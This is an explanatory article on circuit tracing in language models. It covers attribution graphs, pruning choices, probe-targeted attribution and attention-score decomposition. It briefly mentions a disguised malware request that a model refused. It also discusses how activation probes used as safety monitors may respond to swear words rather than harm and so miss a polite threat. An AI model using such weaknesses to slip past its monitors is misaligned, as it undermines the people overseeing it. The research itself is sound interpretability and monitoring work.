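The edge formula is closely related to attribution patching, since activation times gradient estimates how much the target would fall if the source were set to zero. Here the estimate is exact for the direct effect because the local replacement model is linear between features. But this doesn't solve the problem of saturated attention. In the earlier example of a head that switches from Mary to John, the gradient on the clean run picked up a small part of the effect. An attribution graph would show none of it, because the attention weights are held fixed.

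Zero is also a more natural baseline for a feature than for an attention head, since most features are inactive on most tokens. Without a contrast prompt, effects common to both names don't cancel, so the graph can include features that only make a name likely, along with those that favour Mary over John.

### How the output tokens shape the graph

The trace begins at output nodes, one for each candidate token. Ameisen and colleagues take the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to 10 tokens. They call the 95% threshold arbitrary and say that fewer than three tokens are usually enough.

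Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph according to each node's influence on the output nodes:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix C.
3. Multiply the values along each path and add up all the paths between each pair of nodes, which gives B = C + C² + C³ + … = (I − C)⁻¹ − I.
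4. Score each node by its total influence on the output nodes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities: score(n) = Σ_t P(t) × B(t, n).
5. Keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and all but about one edge in 500.

In the earlier example with three possible tokens, Mary (0.665) and John (0.245) cover only 91% of the probability, so "the" becomes an output node too. N adds 3 to the logits of both names, M adds 2 to Mary's and S takes 1 from Mary's. Suppose another component, R, supplies the logit of 2 for "the". By absolute weight, N then accounts for half of Mary's incoming edges and all of John's, so its score is 0.665 × 0.5 + 0.245 × 1 = 0.58.

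The table gives each component's share of the total absolute effect on four possible targets.

| Target | N | M | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three output nodes, weighted by probability | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Mary's logit | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Sum of the three logits | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Mary's logit minus John's | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

With the weighted output nodes, N and M account for just under 80% of the influence, so pruning keeps them and removes S and R. With the logit difference, N has no influence and disappears, while S moves up to second place. The choice of output tokens therefore affects which nodes the researcher sees, even with the same model and prompt.

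For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the research model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and the graph has at least nine output nodes, including golf, football and tennis. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general. The other starts at "Michael Jordan" and raises the logit of basketball while lowering that of football. A trace from the difference between these two logits would probably keep the second path and lose much of the first. That would suit a study of how the model connects Jordan to basketball, but it would hide how the model comes to name a sport at all.

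### The defaults in circuit-tracer

Most researchers outside Anthropic can produce these graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library. By default, it traces from the 10 most likely tokens or from those that make up 95% of the probability, whichever set is smaller. Users can change the number of tokens or supply another function of the logits, such as a logit difference. The library requires a transcoder for every MLP block, and its package page lists existing ones for several open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

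The maximum of 10 matters more for these models than the original work's "fewer than three" suggests. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Austin" had a probability of 0.441, followed by "not" (0.077), "the" (0.053), "Texas" (0.041) and "Fort" (0.036). These five total 0.65, and even if the next five were all as likely as "Fort", the top 10 would total only 0.83, so the default would make all 10 into output nodes. Part of the graph would then explain why the model might output "not" or "the". A researcher interested only in "Austin" can trace from that token alone, or from the difference between it and another city.

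The default graph still revealed features for Texas, which the prompt never mentions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and set features for California to 10 times their activation on a similar prompt about Oakland. "Sacramento" then became the top prediction with probability 0.303, and "Austin" fell to 0.087. The Texas features therefore seem to be a real intermediate step, although changes this large show more about what the features can do than how much they normally contribute.

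Pruning is a separate choice. The example code in the paper keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence, while Ameisen and colleagues keep 98% of the edge influence. These thresholds and the output tokens are both worth checking when comparing graphs from different papers.

### Tracing from a sum of logits

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, combine the top tokens into a single target. ADAG is a system that traces a circuit, groups units with similar roles and uses language models to describe each group. It traces individual MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoder and has no reconstruction error. Its score for a neuron is

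score = activation × ∂(z(t₁) + … + z(t₅)) / ∂(activation)

where t₁ to t₅ are the five most likely tokens. By default, it keeps neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of the target. Like the method of Ameisen and colleagues, it freezes the nonlinearities and blocks gradients through queries and keys.

A sum is convenient because one backward pass scores every neuron, but it gives every token's logit the same weight. In the table above, R's share doubles from 0.09 to 0.18 because "the" counts as much as "Mary". When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one of the five tokens, the other four may still make up most of the target.

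A more serious problem is that opposite effects cancel. A neuron that adds 2 to Mary's logit and takes 2 from John's changes the logit difference by 4 but leaves the sum unchanged, so ADAG would drop it. With separate output nodes, the same neuron has two edges, and taking absolute values keeps both. ADAG later calculates each neuron's contribution to each token, which can reveal opposing effects, but only for neurons that passed the threshold.

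The threshold also depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit raises the target by 50, which raises the score required for a neuron to stay in the circuit. The sum is still a reasonable choice for finding what supports a group of likely answers, but a logit difference is much better for explaining why the model ranked one likely token above another.

### An acronym, step by step

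Ameisen and colleagues' main worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". This target is convenient because "DAG" is a single token with a probability of 99.2%, so it is the only output node. If the tokeniser had split the acronym into letters, a trace from the next token would have explained only the "D".

The graph has three main paths, one for each remaining word:

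- Features for "Digital" activate features that promote a "D" in the right place.
- Features for "Analytics" do the same for "A".
- Features for "Group" do the same for "G".

The letter features feed into other features that promote "DA" or "DAG", and these raise the output logit. Each word also has a direct edge to the output through attention heads alone. Two other groups of features, one for being in an acronym and one for the acronym starting with "N", also support the answer.

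These paths come from a simplified diagram in which each box stands for several features. For example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different forms and contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand because they have the same role here. A different grouping might make the mechanism look simpler or more complicated, so the individual edges are worth checking too.

The word "National" hardly appears in the graph. One of the features that promotes "DAG" receives 0.068 from a feature for "D" and 0.065 from one for "A", but only 0.011 from a feature for "National". This is partly expected, since the "N" is already in the prompt. But the next letter has to come from "Digital", and the model presumably uses "National" to determine that. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the word mainly affects where the attention heads attend, and the graph treats attention patterns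 as fixed. So a weak edge from a word doesn't show that the model doesn't use the word. The same limitation can hide nearly the whole mechanism when the model answers a multiple-choice question or repeats a name from earlier in the text.

The strongest input to the same "DAG" feature is negative. It comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word and contributes −0.153, more than twice the magnitude of any positive input. Pruning uses absolute values, so negative inputs can stay in the graph. However, the graph includes only active features, so it can't show a feature that the model has suppressed completely.

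To test the paths, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Group" features. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and "ADA" became the top prediction at 85%. Reversing the features for each word also weakened the corresponding letter features, as the graph predicts.

These tests are weaker than they look, for reasons the paper acknowledges. The experimenters froze the attention weights during the interventions, so the tests couldn't check the explanation for "National". Freezing the weights also makes a direct edge almost certain to pass, since the intervention repeats much of the calculation that produced the edge. Effects on later features and the output are more informative. The experimenters also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect for each group. Even then, fully reversing a feature wasn't always enough to change the output much. For example, the feature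 for "A" had little effect on the output until they multiplied it by −5.

### Where error nodes end a trace

Each error term also appears in the graph as an error node, which has edges to later features and to the output but no incoming edges. A trace has to stop at an error node because the graph has no information about what produced the error. In the acronym graph, error nodes at the final "N" contribute 0.040 and 0.036 to the "DAG" feature described above, more than "National" does.

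Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the errors matter. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than errors. The stricter replacement score counts only influence that can be traced through the graph all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For one prompt from a patent document, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.

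Path length probably explains most of this gap. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, a path of two steps retains 0.8² = 64% of the influence and a path of four steps only 41%. So even when errors are a small part of each feature's input, they can account for most of the influence along a long path.

Pruning has a similar cost. If pruned nodes count as errors, the completeness of a graph for another acronym falls as follows:

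| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Sometimes error nodes hide almost all of the circuit. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. The graph showed features related to refusal at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They attribute this to the text being unlike most of the transcoder's training data. Choosing another output token wouldn't help much, because the missing information is at the input. A researcher could try an ordinary wording of the same request, but the model might recognise it in a different way.

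### How well the graphs predict the model

The local replacement model matches the original by construction, so the useful test is whether both respond the same way to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this at several levels.

On 20 prompts, each feature was removed in turn, and the effect was measured as the KL divergence between the old and new outputs. A feature's influence score predicted this effect better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. This supports using influence to prune the graph, though it doesn't show that the remaining graph is complete.

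They then compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of removing the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. So the graph is a fairly good guide to which features affect which, but the correlation is weaker evidence about the size of the effects and, because it uses absolute values, no evidence about their direction.

In the last and strictest test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences then grew with every layer. The direction became gradually less accurate, while the size could become badly wrong. They suspect that the frozen normalisation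 causes the errors in size, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the replacement doesn't. Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but were, if anything, slightly less faithful in this test.

The acronym experiment could work so well despite this rapid decline in accuracy because it changed whole groups of features by a large amount and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. More precise predictions are less reliable. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as though the model had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

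A single edge between nearby layers is therefore easier to trust than a path that runs from an early feature to the output. To test a longer path, the researcher should change the early feature in the original model and measure both the intermediate features and the output. If attention might be involved, the researcher should also let the attention weights change.

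## Starting from a feature or a probe direction

A trace from the output misses any signal that the output doesn't depend on, such as component D's repeated-name signal in the worked example. Real models can also represent something that the next token doesn't express. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues with "The platform", which the model completes with "removed". A trace from "removed" may explain the choice of verb, but it doesn't directly explain how the model recognised the quotation as toxic.

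Some safety monitors are linear classifiers that check a model's activations for toxicity or deception. Anyone who relies on one needs to know what it responds to, whatever the model writes.

### Setting up the target

The target is the dot product of a direction and the residual stream:

S = θ · x(ℓ, i)

where θ is the direction and x(ℓ, i) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position i. For a probe, θ holds the classifier's weights. For a transcoder feature, it is the encoder vector, and S is the feature's input before thresholding (leaving out any bias or normalisation). The procedure has five steps:

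1. Choose the direction, and check that it separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it.
2. Choose the layer and the token position at which to read it.
3. Compute S on the prompt and, if possible, on a contrast prompt that lacks the concept.
4. Trace back from S with patching, gradients or an attribution graph, exactly as from a logit.
5. Ablate the parts that the trace found, and record both S and the model's output.

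The second step limits the trace to components before layer ℓ, at position i or earlier, because only these can affect S. The arithmetic is simpler than for a logit because there is no final normalisation between the components' outputs and S. S is exactly the sum of the dot products of θ with the embedding and with each earlier output.

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe for repeated names and reads it at the second "John" in the name task. The contrast prompt has "Alice" at that position. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

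| Source | "John gave" | "Alice gave" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| First MLP block | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate token head | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total score | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The MLP block supplies a quarter of the score, so a trace from the score alone would include it, even though it contributes the same amount whether or not a name repeats. A probe score of zero also has no special meaning, because the classifier compares the score with a threshold, which here might be 6. It is therefore usually better to trace the difference in score between two prompts, or at least to report the threshold next to the score.

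If ablation lowers the score but doesn't change the output, the ablated parts build the signal, but this output doesn't depend on them. If both change, the model may use the signal, or the same parts may affect the output by another route. A more direct test is to change only the signal. When θ has length 1, adding (S_new − S)θ to the residual stream changes the score from S to S_new without changing the components perpendicular to θ. In the example, adding −4θ would lower the score to 4, its value on the contrast prompt, and any change in the output would be due to that edit.

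The package page for *circuit-tracer*, the attribution graph library by Hanna and colleagues, lists a tutorial on using particular logits or directions as custom targets. The page describes version 0.5.0, released from a fork of the original project, and doesn't specify the layer at which the library applies a direction. A researcher with a probe from layer 14 should check this first, because the same vector applied at the end of the model is a different target.

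### Tracing a single feature

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed the feature-to-feature trace that attribution graphs later built on. They trained a separate transcoder for each layer, so for two features at the same position the edge formula reduces to

contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Only the activation a_s depends on the prompt. The dot product of the decoder vector d_s and the encoder vector e_t is fixed by the weights, so a researcher can also look up which features would activate t on other prompts. The algorithm keeps the largest contributions, treats each contributing feature as a new target, and repeats.

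Similarly, the dot product of e_t with each token embedding ranks the vocabulary by how directly each token would activate the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from layer 8 and tried to work out what each one responds to without seeing any text. They knew only the position of a token in the dataset and the features active around it. For feature 355, they chose a token where its activation was 11.91 and traced back:

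- At the token itself, the main contributors were features for semicolons.
- One position earlier, there was a feature for years such as 1973 and 1971.
- Two positions earlier, there was a feature for surnames.
- Six positions earlier, there was a feature for an opening bracket.

They guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons between citations. When they looked at the text, the token came from "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

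Working blind protected against confirmation bias, because the researchers couldn't look for a circuit that matched examples they had already seen. They weren't completely blind, since many first-layer features respond to a single token and so nearly reveal the text. Dunefsky and colleagues barred the use of those activations in six of the studies. They checked their results against the text that activates the feature most strongly, but a feature may respond to other things at lower activations. The trace also doesn't cover what the model does with the citation feature afterwards.

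In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) traced a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary model that reconstructs the same activation it reads, unlike a transcoder. On text such as "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", the main positive contribution came from a first-layer feature for opening brackets, mostly through one attention head. This contribution was 104% of the target feature's activation at "1", 103% at "2" and 314% at "3".

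Shares above 100% are possible because other contributions are negative. A feature for closing brackets suppresses the target, so at "3", just after the inner bracket closes, two large contributions nearly cancel. A trace that kept only positive contributions would miss what switches the feature off. Most tokens inside brackets don't obviously depend on the brackets, so a trace that starts from the next token might not find this mechanism.

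Ge and colleagues check such a circuit by measuring how much of the target's activation it accounts for. In a linear graph, the contributions of the starting nodes add up to that activation, so the researcher can calculate the circuit's share without ablating anything, which avoids interference from backup components. But the sum only applies to the graph with attention held fixed, so it can't replace an intervention in the model.

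### Tracing a classifier built on activations

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) traced a model's internal computation to repair a classifier. The team trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to distinguish professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could score perfectly by detecting gender, and its accuracy on held-out data with the same pattern couldn't have revealed that it was doing so.

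Their method, SHIFT, traces the classifier back to sparse autoencoder features and sets to zero those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit to be irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy measures how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

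| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. After retraining on only the original biased data, the classifiers did as well as ones trained on balanced data. This is strong evidence that the trace had found what the classifiers responded to. But gender is an easy correlate to spot, and a person inspecting the features might miss a subtler one.

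Marks and colleagues used the negative log-probability of the correct label as the target. Its gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident, a weakness it shares with the log-probability of a token. They used integrated gradients with ten steps, which reduces the problem. The raw score is the better target when using a single gradient.

### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Palit and colleagues combined probes with attribution graphs in a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. It builds the graph from a cross-layer transcoder in the usual way, but the trace begins at a probe score instead of a token. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with probes for four concepts:

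| Concept | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Toxic sentences | The same sentences reworded to remove the toxicity |
| Sentiment | Favourable film reviews | Unfavourable film reviews |
| Reasoning | Questions that combine several facts | Questions that need one fact |
| Truthfulness | True statements, including ones about cities and translations | False statements of the same kinds |

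Each probe direction is the difference between the two classes' mean activations at the last token, scaled to length 1. Palit and colleagues used 5,000 examples per class and held out a fifth of them. They measured accuracy after adjusting the probe for the spread of the data, which changed its direction slightly, but they traced from the unadjusted version. Readers therefore don't know how well the traced directions classify.

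Among the layers with close to the best accuracy, they chose the one where the mean score of the positive examples rose most steeply. Accuracy alone doesn't show where the model computes a concept, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added and the concept can stay readable for many layers afterward. The aim is sensible, but the rule has two weaknesses. A layer that adds 20 to the scores of both toxic and harmless sentences would look important without separating them any better. The raw score also grows with the length of the residual stream vector, which tends to increase with depth. The gap between the two classes' scores, divided by the spread within them, would be a better guide.

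Palit and colleagues also report that the shape of a layer's graph predicts the accuracy of its probe. In Gemma, predicted and actual accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91. Their test kept each combination of concept and layer entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. But graphs from neighbouring layers are about 90% alike through much of the network, so a model trained on layer 12 already has much of the information about layer 13. In a harder test, where the concept being predicted was left out of training, the correlation stayed above 0.9 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma. In Llama it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48, so the result may not extend beyond Gemma.

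Their main experiment compared two graphs for each prompt, one traced from the probe and one from the next token. They ablated the features found only in the probe graph, those found only in the token graph, and those found in both. Each cell in the table gives the probe score after the ablation and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed.

| Concept and layer | Probe accuracy | Original score | Probe-only removed | Token-only removed | Shared removed |
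|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity, 22 | 90.0% | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment, 21 | 80.1% | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning, 15 | 87.6% | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness, 14 | 88.2% | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity, 14 | 90.9% | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
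| Llama, sentiment, 15 | 63.0% | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning, 9 | 76.5% | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness, 1 | 55.2% | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Toxicity in Gemma gives the clearest result. Removing the probe-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing any tokens, while removing the token-only features changed every token but barely changed the score. Palit and colleagues conclude that models use separate circuits to encode a concept and to choose the next token.

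Truthfulness fits this pattern much less well. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 12 points and changed a quarter of the tokens, while removing the shared features took away 93% of the score. In Llama, removing the probe's features changed the score by only −0.001, compared with −0.020 for the token-only features. The probe was barely better than guessing in Llama, so this result is weak evidence about how the model represents truth.

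The sentiment result in Llama is odd for a different reason. The prompts were negative reviews, and the ablation moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. Palit and colleagues say that this correctly reduced the size of the score, but 2.40 is about five times as far from zero, on the other side. Removing the evidence for a concept should bring the score to a neutral value, unless the remaining features had been pushing the score strongly in the opposite direction.

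The number of prompts behind these figures is also uncertain. Palit and colleagues report using 50 per concept, but shares such as 17%, 25% and 67% can't come from 50 prompts. They may have dropped some prompts before calculating the percentages.

### Whether the two circuits are separate

Features above the probe's layer can't affect the probe. If many of the token-only features are above it, removing them can't change the score, whether or not the model has separate circuits. Palit and colleagues describe both graphs as extracted at the probe's layer, but they don't say whether the token graph excludes later layers or how many of the ablated features are in each layer.

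| Concept and layer | Probe-only | Shared | Token-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity, 22 | 190 | 166 | 347 |
| Gemma, sentiment, 21 | 203 | 174 | 394 |
| Gemma, reasoning, 15 | 130 | 195 | 539 |
| Gemma, truthfulness, 14 | 168 | 190 | 297 |
| Llama, toxicity, 14 | 244 | 169 | 203 |
| Llama, sentiment, 15 | 168 | 112 | 289 |
| Llama, reasoning, 9 | 115 | 206 | 372 |
| Llama, truthfulness, 1 | 11 | 12 | 359 |

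In Llama, the probe graph shrinks from 413 features for toxicity at layer 14 to 23 for truthfulness at layer 1, as expected when the trace can use so few layers. The token graph stays almost the same size, with 372 features for toxicity and 371 for truthfulness, so it probably covers the whole model. In that case, 14 of Llama's 16 layers come after the truthfulness probe and could not have affected it, so the near-zero change in its score is not evidence of separation.

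The problem is smaller for probes in late layers. Only three of Gemma's 26 layers come after the toxicity probe, though they could still hold many of the features that directly promote the next token. Llama's sentiment probe is at the last layer, so nearly all the token-only features could have affected it, but removing them changed its score by only 0.01. This is the table's best evidence for this half of the claim, although a probe with 63% accuracy is a poor measure of sentiment.

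The ablated sets also differ in size. In Gemma, the token-only set is between 1.8 and 4.1 times as large as the probe-only set, so removing it would probably do more damage even if its features were no more important. Size can't be the whole explanation, because for toxicity in Llama the token-only set is smaller and removing it still changed every token. The experiment needed a control that removed random features matched for number, layer and activation, but Palit and colleagues don't report one.

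Removing the probe-only features is the more informative half of the experiment, since features below the probe can affect both the score and the output. In seven of the eight cases, removing them changed no token. The way the sets were built makes this likely, because a feature counts as probe-only if pruning left it out of the token graph, which means its estimated influence on the token was already small. The result shows that these estimates were roughly right. The experiment counts only changes in the top token, so it would miss a fall in that token's probability from 90% to 50%.

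The shared features are the strongest reason to doubt that the circuits are separate. In Gemma, they make up between 46% and 60% of each probe graph. For toxicity, removing them lowered the score by 66 points, compared with 61 for the probe-only features, and changed 38% of the tokens. It is fairer to say that the two circuits overlap heavily and that each has some features that matter little to the other. Tracing from the probe is still worthwhile, because a trace from the token would have missed the 190 probe-only features for toxicity.

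A cleaner experiment would restrict both graphs to layers that can affect the probe, remove sets of equal size, and record the change in the token's logit and the probe's threshold. Without the threshold, even the drop from 102.5 to 41.3 is hard to interpret, because a score of 41.3 might still count as toxic.

### The concept or something that comes with it

A probe can separate two sets of examples by anything that differs between them. The toxicity data pairs each toxic sentence with a reworded version on the same topic. Palit and colleagues argue that this isolates the intent to harm, but the rewording also removes the swear words. The two features that best predicted the toxicity score were both in the first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence, and the other to expletives and slurs. The probe may therefore detect offensive vocabulary, and it could fail on a polite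 threat or on a sentence that quotes a slur to criticise it.

The other probes raise similar doubts:

- The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on good and bad reviews. It seems to mark the text as a film review.
- One reasoning feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". It appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and of no single-fact prompts, so the probe may partly detect how the question is phrased.
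- One truthfulness feature responds to place names. It can't tell whether "The capital of France is Berlin" is true, because Berlin is a place in true statements as well.

These descriptions are uncertain. Palit and colleagues found the features by using them to predict the score, without removing each one to see its effect. They also describe one first-layer feature as detecting slurs in the toxicity graphs and film-review style in the sentiment graphs, so at least one label is incomplete. The probe could also combine weak cues into something closer to the concept than any single feature suggests.

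Held-out accuracy can't show whether a probe detects the concept or a correlated cue when the held-out examples contain the same cues. The researcher needs examples with only the concept or only the cue, such as harmful sentences without swear words and friendly sentences with them. Marks and colleagues could show that their classifier relied on gender because they had biographies of male nurses and female professors. It is best to check this before tracing, since even an accurate graph of a swear-word detector doesn't explain how the model recognises harm.

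### A target that is silent on the prompt

Sometimes the model behaves as it does because a feature stays off. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question, or makes up an answer, the researcher has to find what kept the "can't answer" features off, but an attribution graph leaves out inactive features by default.

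A model has millions of inactive features on any prompt, and almost all of them are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They considered only features active on at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is active on the Batkin prompt but inactive on the Jordan prompt is a candidate, and the natural place to read it on the Jordan prompt is the position where it is active on the Batkin prompt.

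The target should then be the feature's input before thresholding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2:

| Input to the feature | "Michael Batkin" | "Michael Jordan" |
|---|---|---|
| From the question | 6 | 6 |
| From features for known names | 0 | −7 |
| Total before thresholding | 6 | −1 |
| Activation | 6 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt, the activation is zero and stays at zero if its input changes slightly, so its gradient is zero. The input before thresholding is −1, and tracing it back reveals the −7 from the features for known names that kept the feature off. That −7 is the entire difference between the two prompts, because the question contributes the same amount to both.

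One pair of names is not enough, since many features respond to Jordan or to basketball and have nothing to do with whether the model can answer. Comparing several unrelated pairs should filter out most of these. The researcher can then switch on the remaining candidates for a known name and see whether the model declines to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports a similar experiment with sparse autoencoder directions that detect whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Steering along these directions made the model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. It also disrupted later attention heads that normally carry facts about the entity to the last token. An attribution graph with frozen attention would miss that part.

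Ameisen and colleagues suggest another way to find silent features, which needs no contrast prompt. The researcher removes one active feature at a time and looks for inactive features that switch on. In the example, removing a single feature that contributes −7 would raise the input from −1 to 6 and reveal the "can't answer" feature. If two features each contributed −7, removing either one would raise the input only to −1, and the search would miss the feature.

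## Starting from an attention score

On some prompts, the model produces its answer mainly by selecting which tokens to attend to. An attribution graph does not show how the model makes that selection, because it holds attention weights fixed.

One such prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and a trace from that token leads back to features on the "B" in front of the second option. This explains where the letter came from, but the model could have copied "A" or "C" in the same way, and the graph doesn't show how it picked 1945. The same thing happens with "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token.

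*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) fills this gap by treating the attention score between two positions as a separate target.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's score for attending from position i to position j is the dot product of a query and a key:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x(i)) · (W_K x(j)) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream rewrites each x as a sum of active features, each with an activation and a direction f. If the activations are a_m at position i and b_n at position j, multiplying out gives

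score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (f_mᵀ W_QK f_n)

Each term belongs to one feature on the query side and one on the key side. It is large only if both are active and the head's weights connect them. The complete sum also has terms for biases and for the autoencoder's error, and with these it equals the score exactly. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which changes W_QK from one pair of positions to the next.)

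Here is an invented case for a head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", with activations in brackets:

| Query feature | Key feature "name" (3) | Key feature "name of an aunt" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2 |

The score is 5.4, and two of the four pairs account for 5 of that. The "Aunt" feature contributes only where the key side has an aunt's name. Scoring each feature separately wouldn't show this.

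Real positions have far more pairs. If each side has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues list them by size. The earlier *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained a mask to remove pairs that don't affect a head's attention pattern.

### From the score to the attention weight

The softmax computes each weight by comparing scores across positions, so one score isn't enough to explain a weight. Suppose the text also mentions a friend called Tom, whose name activates "name" at 3 but not "name of an aunt". Tom's score is 3. If the softmax covers only these two positions, the weight on Sally is 1/(1 + e^−2.4), or 0.92.

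The largest pair in the table, "a name comes next" and "name", adds 3 to both scores, so removing it leaves the weight at 0.92. Removing the smaller pair, "Aunt" and "name of an aunt", lowers the weight to 0.60. The larger pair increases attention to names over ordinary words, while the smaller one increases attention to Sally over Tom. To explain why a head attends to one position over another, the researcher should trace the difference between their scores, just as with two logits. This difference also avoids the problem of saturated attention because it is computed before the softmax.

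Sometimes the score at the attended position explains almost nothing. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) tested a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku on 185 sentences that list five cities and claim that all are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. The head therefore favored the foreign city because its weights lowered the scores of the other four, while barely affecting the foreign city's own score.

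Kamath and colleagues' method calculates the pairs at every position, including negative ones. But it can't automatically pick out the important negative ones, so the researcher has to inspect the competing positions by hand.

### Choosing the head and the two positions

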